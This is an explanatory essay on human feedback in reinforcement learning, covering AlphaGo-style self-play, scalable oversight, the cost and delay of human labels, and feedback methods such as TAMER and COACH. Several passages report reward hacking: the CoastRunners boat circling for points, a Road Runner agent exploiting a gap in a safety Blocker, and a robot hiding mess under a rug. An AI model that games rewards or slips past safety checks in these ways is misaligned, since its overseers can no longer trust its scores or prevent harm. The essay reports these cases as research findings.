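# Human feedback in reinforcement-learning loops: what it adds to the reward and what it costs in training speed and scale

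## Self-play, human feedback and the trade-off between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and the same method now helps to shape the language models behind chatbots. The rules of a board game supply the score, but for most other goals, such as a useful summary or a tidy room, a person has to judge the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a program using a score learned from such judgements. People's time is much scarcer than computer time, so involving them affects how fast training can go, and perhaps how far.

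### How reinforcement learning works

A program learning noughts and crosses looks at the board and gives each empty square a probability of being chosen. This rule for choosing is the program's *policy*, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Placing a mark is an *action*, and one full game is an *episode*. At the end of the game, the program gets a *reward* of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. At first it might pick each of the nine squares with probability 1/9, about 0.11. If it opens in the centre and wins, the *update* adjusts the network's numbers so that the centre's probability rises a little, perhaps to 0.12, and the probabilities of its later moves in that game rise too. After a loss, the probabilities of the moves it played all fall.

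A single game is weak evidence of which moves were good, because the reward arrives only at the end. A lost game may contain good moves that the update penalizes along with the blunder. These errors average out over thousands of games, because good moves appear in more wins than losses. This is the main reason reinforcement learning needs so many episodes, and why people who run it care about *throughput*, the amount of scored experience a training run processes per unit of time.

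Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, write the goal in its standard form:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is a policy, τ is an episode played with it, and r is the reward function, which scores taking action a in situation s. The factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

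The episodes in that formula come from the policy under training, which keeps changing. Games played by its current version are *on-policy data*. Older games come from weaker versions, but some algorithms still reuse them. Liu and Wang's program, QZero, stores old moves and learns from random samples of them. Fresh games take only computing time when rules do the scoring, but when people do it, each new version of the policy produces behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

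### Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

In *self-play*, the learning program, or agent, generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. The best-known cases come from the AI company DeepMind. Its first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play with only the rules.

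For any board position the network gives two outputs: a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a guess at who will win, v. Before each move the program runs a tree search. It plays out 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, in about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often it explored each move. Those counts give a second list of probabilities, **π** (the search's policy, as distinct from the network's own), which is usually much better than the first. The program picks its move from **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to make this quantity small:

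$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term moves the predicted winner closer to the actual winner. The second moves the network's first guess about moves closer to the result of the look-ahead search, and the third stops the numbers in the network from growing too large. A better network then guides a better search, which gives better targets for the next round. Much of the playing strength comes from the search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished network scored 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search.

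About seven weeks later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The table gives the figures from both papers, with games per second calculated from the totals.

| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Games per second | Result |
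|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 19 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run with a larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 8 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 1,360 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 560 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
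| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 170 | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi, and AlphaGo Master was a later version of AlphaGo that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. In the final AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a different Go run, in which AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

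The speed came from hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 64 newer ones to train its networks on those games, so nearly all the chips generated experience. AlphaGo Zero's network trained on 64 graphics processors and 19 ordinary servers; the four TPUs often mentioned in accounts of it ran the finished player. A team with far less hardware can train for longer. Liu and Wang trained QZero on seven graphics cards for five months, and it reached roughly the level of the original AlphaGo. A team that wants more scored games can therefore buy more chips or wait longer, without hiring people to score them.

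### Why the games needed no supervisor

Scoring a finished game of Go takes a few lines of arithmetic. Liu and Wang calculate the score from Black's side as Black's area minus White's area, minus 7.5 points to make up for Black moving first. A positive number means Black won. The calculation takes almost no computation compared with the search that produced the game, and it gives the same answer every time. The rules also determine exactly which position follows from each move, so a program can simulate thousands of possible continuations.

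DeepMind's researchers had to make a few choices to get a score this clean. Human scoring conventions for Go don't give a definite answer if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter formal version called Tromp-Taylor scoring. To save computing time, the program also resigned games that looked lost. It could have won some of those games, so resigning put errors into the reward. The researchers switched resignation off in 10% of games and used the results to keep the share of wrong resignations below 5%. So even in self-play, they accepted a slightly less accurate reward to get through more games in the same computing time.

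Liu and Wang ran into a different gap. Earlier Go programs, once a result was no longer in doubt, stopped fighting for every point as a human would. A pure win-or-loss reward gives no reason to fight. They added a bonus for the margin:

$$r = \operatorname{sign}(\text{score}) \cdot \left(5 + 2\log_{10}(1 + |\text{score}|)\right)$$

A half-point win now earns a reward of about 5.35, and a win by 9.5 points earns about 7.04. The rules of Go contain no bonus for larger wins. Two people added it to the reward by hand to reflect their preference about how the game should look.

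### What other tasks lack

Outside games, the reward often has to be written by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "clean" in terms of camera pixels. A good summary is no easier to define. One can count its words or check how many it shares with the original, but a bad summary can score well on both.

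A substitute like that can lead to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The classic case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to test its learning programs. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how, after training, the boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

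The points in CoastRunners were as easy to compute and as exact as the score in Go, but they measured something other than the race. Winning is the goal in Go, so a program that finds a strange way to win has still done what its designers wanted. In CoastRunners, hitting targets was a stand-in for racing, and training optimized it until a higher score no longer meant better racing. OpenAI's researchers thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. That seems plausible for a failure anyone can spot in ten seconds of video, though the post reports no test of it.

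### Scalable oversight

The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One is reward hacking, which is among the cases where the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Another is *scalable oversight*, where the designer has a way to get the right answer but can't practically use it often.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside phones. Asking people in the office whether they have lost anything would settle most doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask about every object. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that for each training episode, so training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such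 as whether the user looks pleased or the floor is visibly dirty. A robot trained on these signs alone could score well by pushing the mess under a rug.

Amodei and colleagues formalized this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them. Suppose a robot cleans the office 10,000 times and a person inspects the result 100 times. The simplest method learns only from those 100 episodes and ignores the other 9,900, which makes learning very slow. The challenge is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if the person had inspected every result.

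The paper suggests several ways to use the unscored episodes. One is to train a second model on the scored episodes to estimate the reward for the rest, as RLHF does. The agent could also choose to ask about the episodes it would learn the most from. Even without a score, an episode can help it learn how the world behaves, for example that spilling a bucket makes the floor wet. As a first test, the paper proposes an Atari video game in which the agent gets only a few direct reward signals and has to work out that the number on the screen predicts them.

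### Slower training and limited training

People can supply a reward where no rule exists, or repair a bad reward, but they are slow, cost money and are in short supply. Christiano and colleagues call using their feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In some earlier methods, the agent learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. A thousand hours of that is about half a year of full-time work for one person, and the Atari games in Christiano and colleagues' experiments need thousands of hours. They concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

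People who make this complaint often conflate two claims, that supervision slows training down and that it limits what training can achieve. If AlphaZero's chess run had used a human referee in place of the rules, a referee who never made a mistake but needed a minute per game would have taken about 84 years, working day and night, to get through 44 million games. The resulting player would have been just as strong. With a referee who answered instantly but mistook certain drawn endings for wins, the run would have finished in nine hours, but the player would have learned to steer for those endings, and more training would have strengthened that tendency.

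Silver and colleagues warn that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system. In DeepMind's Go experiments, they trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to copy expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, was beating it within 24 hours. Human data led to a weaker final player, but it sped up early training, contrary to the complaint that it slows training down.

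I wouldn't stretch that result very far, though.

AlphaGo Master also trained on human games before self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but Master also used hand-made features that Zero did not, so we can't tell from their match how much of the gap came from the human games.

Human judgement can also train a program on a wider range of tasks than human demonstrations can. Christiano and colleagues point out that people can recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A program trained on people's judgements can in principle become better at the task than they are, until they can no longer tell better behaviour from worse.

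The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two separate problems, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work such as summaries of whole books or intricate computer code. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes scalable oversight in terms of the second problem, as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. More money helps with the first problem, since a team that hires ten times as many people gets roughly ten times as many judgements. But if none of those people can tell whether a piece of code is secure, the extra judgements will mostly repeat the same mistake.

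## Estimating what human supervision costs a training run

How much people slow a training run down depends on four numbers. Suppose a run has N episodes and people label a fraction q of them. If each label takes h seconds and w raters work at the same time, the human part of the run lasts

$$T_{\text{human}} = \frac{qNh}{w}$$

The effect on the whole run depends on whether the machines wait. If training stops until the answers come in, human time adds to machine time. If training carries on while people answer, the longer of the two sets the pace:

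$$T_{\text{waiting}} = T_{\text{machine}} + T_{\text{human}} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(T_{\text{machine}},\, T_{\text{human}})$$

The formula assumes one label per episode. If three people judge each one, to catch mistakes, h triples.

### A Go run with human referees

The three-day AlphaGo Zero run by Silver and colleagues produced 4.9 million games. If the rules of Go did not determine the winner, someone would have to judge each finished game. The table shows what that would cost at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

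| Games judged | Time per judgement | Human time | Raters needed to finish in three days | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 minutes | 817,000 hours | 11,300 | $5.9 million |
| All | 5 seconds | 6,800 hours | 95 | $49,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 seconds | 68 hours | 1 | $490 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 seconds | 6.8 hours | 1, for part of a day | $49 |

The fourth column assumes that raters work around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, the work would take 284 people instead of 95. Five seconds is also far too short to judge a game of Go. At ten minutes per game, the judging would take about 390 working years.

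To keep pace with training, a team needs q × h × (episodes per second) raters. At 5 seconds of rating time per game, AlphaGo Zero, which played about 19 games a second, would have needed about 95 raters. AlphaZero's chess run, at 1,360 games a second, would have needed 6,800. Faster machines therefore make full human scoring less practical, since a team that buys more chips also has to hire more raters.

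By the same arithmetic, one rater working without breaks can judge about one game in 95 during the three days, so judging fewer than that while training continues adds nothing to the 72 hours. At one game in a thousand, or 4,900 games, the run takes 72 hours if judging and training happen in parallel, and 79 if the machines stand idle during the judging. These figures do not show that 4,900 judged games would be enough to learn from. Each judgement would have to guide the scoring of about a thousand games that nobody looked at, which is roughly the reduction in human judging that Christiano and colleagues report for a reward model.

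### Five hours of feedback for an Atari game

The five-second figure comes from experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Clip length affected h. People needed a while to understand very short clips, while for longer ones the judging time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

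"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also gives the costs of an Atari run. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so computing cost roughly $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Labour was thus the larger expense, but it didn't have to slow the run, because five hours of judging fit easily within a day of training. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 but no time. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they were already close to the point where reducing the number of labels further brings little benefit. The figure makes human feedback look a little too cheap, since it leaves out recruiting and checking the raters, and judging the clips needed no expertise.

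### Blocking every dangerous action

Labelling a sample of episodes works only if the unlabelled ones can do no serious harm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. A person can't block a mistake without watching when it happens, so q was 1 during the first phase of training. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game, replaced dangerous actions with safe ones and penalised the agent for trying them.

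After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over, and the game returned to full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong, where the agent was not allowed to move the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers.

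The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where it had to prevent the agent from losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. After 16 million frames, one agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it let itself die there because repeating the level earned more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, though not to zero. The formula includes only the number of labels, so it would miss the effect of correcting them.

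Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed to train a reliable Blocker. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, there were 166 observations per attempted catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. Multiplying these gives about 16,000 seconds of human time, or a little over four hours.

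The middle number, ρ, can grow very large. An agent new to Pong constantly enters the forbidden zone, but once it has learned to stay out, ρ rises to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. A better-behaved agent can therefore take more human time to supervise, because the person spends nearly all of that time watching safe play.

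For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues considered forbidding the agent to walk off ledges. Learning algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated the human time at a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take a person two and a half years of continuous work.

These projections apply to the 2017 method rather than to human intervention in general. The paper lists ways to shrink each factor, such as agents that look for catastrophes early, or an alarm that calls the person only when the agent enters unfamiliar territory. Such an alarm must never miss a new danger, which is hard to achieve. The system could also hold a suspicious action until someone reviews it, but a moving car or robot often can't wait.

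### Labour cost and delay

Hiring more raters shortens the human part of a run but doesn't make it cheaper. The wage bill is the hourly wage times qNh, which doesn't depend on the number of raters, w. For example, 95 people working for three days cost as much as one person working for 285 days.

Adding raters also does little to shorten turnaround, the time between sending out a batch of questions and getting usable answers back. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares different groups of people labelling the opinions in short texts. Crowdworkers, hired online for small tasks, finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. The crowdworkers cost only about £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one. But if a team paused training for ten such rounds, at two days each, the run would take 20 days longer,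 however quickly any single person answered.

The cost of an idle day depends on the machines. Christiano and colleagues rented a computer for about a dollar an hour, so leaving it idle overnight would have cost them little. At the other extreme, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the AI company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. Much of that will have gone on serving customers, and no single training run would leave all the machines idle, but at this scale a team that makes its machines wait for people could easily lose more on the machines than it pays the people.

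### How training systems avoid waiting

Large training runs lose time to waiting even without human supervision. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Meituan uses to train language models, and reports that writing the answers takes 50–80% of the time in each training step. The longest 1% of answers are more than ten times the median length. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, so extra chips don't make a long answer finish sooner. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, most of the hardware sits idle until the slowest answer is done.

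In asynchronous training, processors that finish early start on new answers instead of waiting, and the system updates the model as soon as enough answers have arrived. DORA runs several versions of the model at once. If version 10 starts a long answer, it also finishes it, even though training may have moved on to version 12 by then. On public benchmarks, DORA processed up to 2.12 times as much experience as synchronous training, with no loss in the quality of the result. Meituan has also used it on thousands of chips to train a 560-billion-parameter model.

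What the system gives up is freshness. The answer from version 10 is now being used to improve version 12, which might not have written it. Yet the usual algorithms for RLHF on language models, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains, work from on-policy data. To compensate, they weight each piece of an old answer by a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

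If the old version chose a word with probability 0.10 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.12, the ratio is 1.2 and the word counts for slightly more. The algorithms limit the ratio's effect so one odd sample can't change the model much. This works when the gap between versions is small, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that when the gap is large, the same safeguard can keep the new model too close to an outdated and worse one.

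Designers therefore set a maximum age for answers, K, counted in updates. A higher K speeds up training but lets in older answers. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested four values on a small model (1.7 billion parameters). With K at 4, the system discarded 33.9% of answers as too old. Raising K to 6 cut that share to 10.7% and increased throughput by 32%. Raising it to 8 increased throughput by another 11%, and 10 brought no further gain. The researchers chose 6.

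Much older data lowers performance unless the algorithm corrects for it well. *GAC* (2026) trained models on answers that were 16 versions old and measured them on seven reasoning benchmarks. One model scored 53.8% with fresh data. With stale data, it scored four to five points lower under two existing correction methods and 53.7% under the paper's own method. At 32 versions, training collapsed without correction but stayed stable with the new method. An automatic system can therefore tolerate a fair amount of lag if its designers plan for it.

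### When the answer comes hours later

Human raters cause much longer delays than the slow processors that training systems are built to accommodate. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the ageing that happens while the model is writing an answer from the ageing that happens while the finished answer waits in a pool. Waiting for a human judgement lengthens the second part, and can lengthen it enormously. In the paper's experiments, the new method reached its best result after 2 hours and 54 minutes, so crowdworkers with a two-day turnaround would have delivered their first batch long after the run was over.

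In a longer run where each update takes five minutes, an answer that a person scores six hours after the model wrote it is 72 versions old, more than twice the largest gap in *GAC*. Raising K enough to admit such answers would fill the training data with answers from long-outdated versions of the model.

The better solution is to train a reward model on people's judgements and have it score new answers as soon as the policy produces them, rather than use each judgement as the reward for a single episode. If someone preferred answer A to answer B, that judgement can still be used as training data after the policy has changed. In the system Christiano and colleagues built, the policy trained, people compared clips and the reward model learned from the comparisons all at the same time, so no part had to wait for another.

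The delay still affects the reward model, which learns from the policy's past behaviour and may score its current behaviour incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem when their contractors worked at uneven rates. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of error-free computer-generated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer computer-generated labels. The researchers suspected that bursts of labelling had concentrated too many labels on a few situations, although human error may explain part of the gap. In one simulated robot task, progress became irregular after a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

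None of this helps in the situation that Saunders and colleagues studied, because a warning has to come before an accident to prevent it, whereas a preference about an agent's behaviour is still useful afterwards.

### What labels cost in 2026

The price of a label varies by a factor of thousands, mostly because h varies. The cheapest labels are for quick decisions that almost anyone can make. In a study of hate speech for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each.

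Comparing two chatbot answers costs more, because someone has to read them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $1.30 per human comparison and one to two cents for a comparison that a language model both writes and judges. The human figure covers only the raters' pay and is derived from a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At $1.30 each, the 5,000 labels behind an Atari run would cost $6,500 instead of $36.

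Expert supervision costs more still. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows Katya, a former journalist who had lost her content marketing work to AI. A recruiter's advertisement offering copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. For each task, she wrote a request that a user might make, an ideal reply, and a detailed list of what makes a reply good. Each task took several hours, and other people then reviewed it. At $45 an hour, three hours of this work costs $135.

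Lawyers can cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, which seems to be near the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertisements from November and early December 2026, covers roles in law, medicine and finance that are open to US residents. The median rate ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Actual pay may be lower than these advertised rates.

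AI companies are buying a great deal of this work. Mercor said in July 2026 that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to the Fortune article *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). The Information reported from a financial document that the company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be some $410 million in six months. Mercor says 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so they would average only about $500 a week each. Most of them are probably working part-time or earning well below the headline rates.

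Mercor has several large competitors, so its revenue is only part of what the industry spends on human judgement. Even so, its annualised revenue of $2 billion comes to about $500 million a quarter from all its customers together, a twentieth of what You estimates that Anthropic alone spent on computing in one quarter. The largest companies today very probably spend much more on computing than on labels, whereas labour cost more than computing in Christiano and colleagues' experiment.

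### Which version of the argument holds

The objection that human supervision loses the speed of self-play is correct if a person has to score every episode, because human time then grows in proportion to N and faster hardware requires more raters. The objection applies even more strongly when a person must approve each action before it happens, at least until something like the Blocker can take over.

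Human involvement slows training down only if q stays near 1 or the machines have to stop for every answer. Christiano and colleagues' system avoided both in 2017, with people labelling less than 1% of the agent's experience while training continued.

The harder case today is expert work, where h is measured in hours. Suppose a company hires 1,000 specialists for a month-long run. Working eight hours a day, every day, at three hours per task, they complete 80,000 tasks. This costs about $11 million at $45 an hour and $96 million at $400, which the largest AI companies can afford and most research groups can't. The run need not take any longer than it would without them. But if it produces 80 million answers, people will have judged only one in a thousand, and the result depends on how well those judgements generalize to the rest.

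## Choosing what to ask people for

When people can judge only one answer in a thousand, it matters how much the learner gets from each judgement. Someone watching a household robot clean a wooden table could score the attempt out of ten or say which of two attempts was better. They could also take the cloth and demonstrate, push the robot's arm onto a better path, explain that this table needs a special cleaner, or mark which steps of the attempt went wrong.

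*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. The most useful dimension for choosing a form of feedback is intent. Scores, comparisons and step-by-step marks evaluate what the agent did. Demonstrations and corrections instruct the agent, and a rule about cleaning products describes something that holds beyond a single attempt. Written comments can do any of these.

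Evaluating usually takes less effort than instructing, because the person only has to recognise good behaviour, but it leaves the agent to work out what it should have done instead. Scores can also be inconsistent between raters, since one person's seven may be another's five. Comparisons avoid this because the rater only has to choose the better of two attempts, but they don't show whether both attempts were excellent or both were terrible.

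### Approval and disapproval in real time

The simplest arrangement gives a trainer one button for approval and another for disapproval, to press while the agent acts. One way to use the presses is to treat them as ordinary rewards for the agent to maximise. Ho (2015) illustrates this with parents who give their daughter a sticker for using the toilet, expecting that she will want more stickers. This can go wrong when, for example, a trainer wants the agent to leave through a door. If the agent gets praise for a step towards the door and nothing for a step back, it gets more praise by walking back and forth than by leaving.

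Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different method, TAMER. It trains a model, Ĥ, to predict how strongly the trainer will approve of each possible action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. For a single action in a single situation, a press of strength h changes the prediction like this, where α sets the size of the step:

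$$\hat{H} \leftarrow \hat{H} + \alpha\,(h - \hat{H})$$

TAMER chooses each action using only the trainer's predicted approval of it. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of an action has already thought about where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards.

Human feedback made early learning much faster in a Tetris experiment, but the players it produced were far from the best. Nine people trained TAMER, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game, while the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison had reached five at most. One of those methods, a genetic algorithm, eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further.

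TAMER's model assumes that an action deserves roughly the same approval whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog either walked through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the detour earned an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour before, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. People judged the same step by whether it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

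MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V is the total expected if it acts as usual from s onward. Positive feedback makes the agent more likely to choose an action, and negative feedback makes it less likely to.

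Suppose a robot that sees a ball can either stay put, which is worth 10, or drive forward, which is worth 2. If it stays half the time, its behaviour is worth 6 on average, so staying has an advantage of 4. Once it stays 90% of the time, the average rises to 9.2 and the advantage shrinks to 0.8. A trainer who rewards improvement over the robot's usual behaviour will give about 4 for staying at first, 0.8 later, and nothing once the robot always stays.

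This fading praise leads TAMER to choose the wrong action. If it predicts a reward of 4 for staying and α is 0.5, one reward of 0.8 lowers the prediction to 2.4, and another lowers it to 1.6. If TAMER predicts 2 for driving forward, because the trainer once praised that in front of a different object, the robot now drives forward, even though the trainer's only feedback in front of this object was praise for staying. With COACH, each small reward makes staying a little more likely.

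Complete silence does no harm in either system. TAMER skips the update when nobody presses a button, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, and feedback of zero leaves COACH's policy unchanged. A system that treated silence as a reward of zero would unlearn even faster than in the example.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a real wheeled robot. After many rapid rewards, a single reward for staying made TAMER drive off. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three and failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these trials show that the problem occurs but not how often ordinary users would run into it.

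### What people do with a reward button

Real trainers don't follow either model exactly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), untrained people taught a simulated robot a new task. They used the reward signal both to judge the robot's past actions and to encourage actions they wanted next. They gave more positive feedback than negative, possibly to motivate the robot, and changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how it learned.

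Generous rewards alone should do COACH little harm. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every action in a given situation, the effects cancel out on average, because the actions can't all become more likely at once. Rewards meant to encourage a future action are a bigger problem, because the algorithm credits them to whatever the robot has just done. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to guide the robot's next action, and its learning improved significantly on several measures. If people want to give both rewards and guidance, it seems better to provide a separate input for each than to guess which one they meant.

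### Bits per hour, and what demonstrations add

Comparisons are easy to give but contain little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the yield at "a few hundred bits per hour" per person. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that the learner could have predicted contains less, and so does an unreliable one. If a rater picks the wrong clip with probability e, one comparison of two evenly matched clips gives

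$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \text{ bits}$$

A comparison between two options gives at most 1 bit of information if the rater is always right, 0.53 bits if the rater is wrong 10% of the time, and none if the rater guesses. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments made about 1,000 comparisons an hour. With a 10% error rate, those comparisons would give at most about 530 bits an hour.

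An hour of demonstrated play contains much more information. The agent in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments chose among 18 actions about 15 times a second. If all 18 were always equally likely, an hour's play would contain about 225,000 bits. The real figure is far lower, because a player moving left will probably still be moving left a fifteenth of a second later, but even 1% of 225,000 bits would be over 2,000. Those bits describe what the player did, including mistakes, while a comparison indicates which result somebody wanted.

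Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, then trained with a reward model fitted to comparisons. They kept collecting comparisons during training. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The results behind this average varied widely between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent acting at random almost never does anything worth rewarding, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. Most of these runs used simulated raters who always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the savings with real raters are less certain.

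The expert played Enduro poorly, and the demonstrations worsened the agent's results in that game. When the researchers automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early attempts, results improved in three games that require a lot of exploration but worsened in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy. Comparisons let the agent outperform the expert. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and beat human players in Pong and Enduro.

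Real raters did worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had told the human raters to judge only the visible outcome, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Thomaz and colleagues had observed the same forward-looking encouragement. Here, the reward model learned to give high reward to the promising behaviour itself, and the agent got stuck repeating it.

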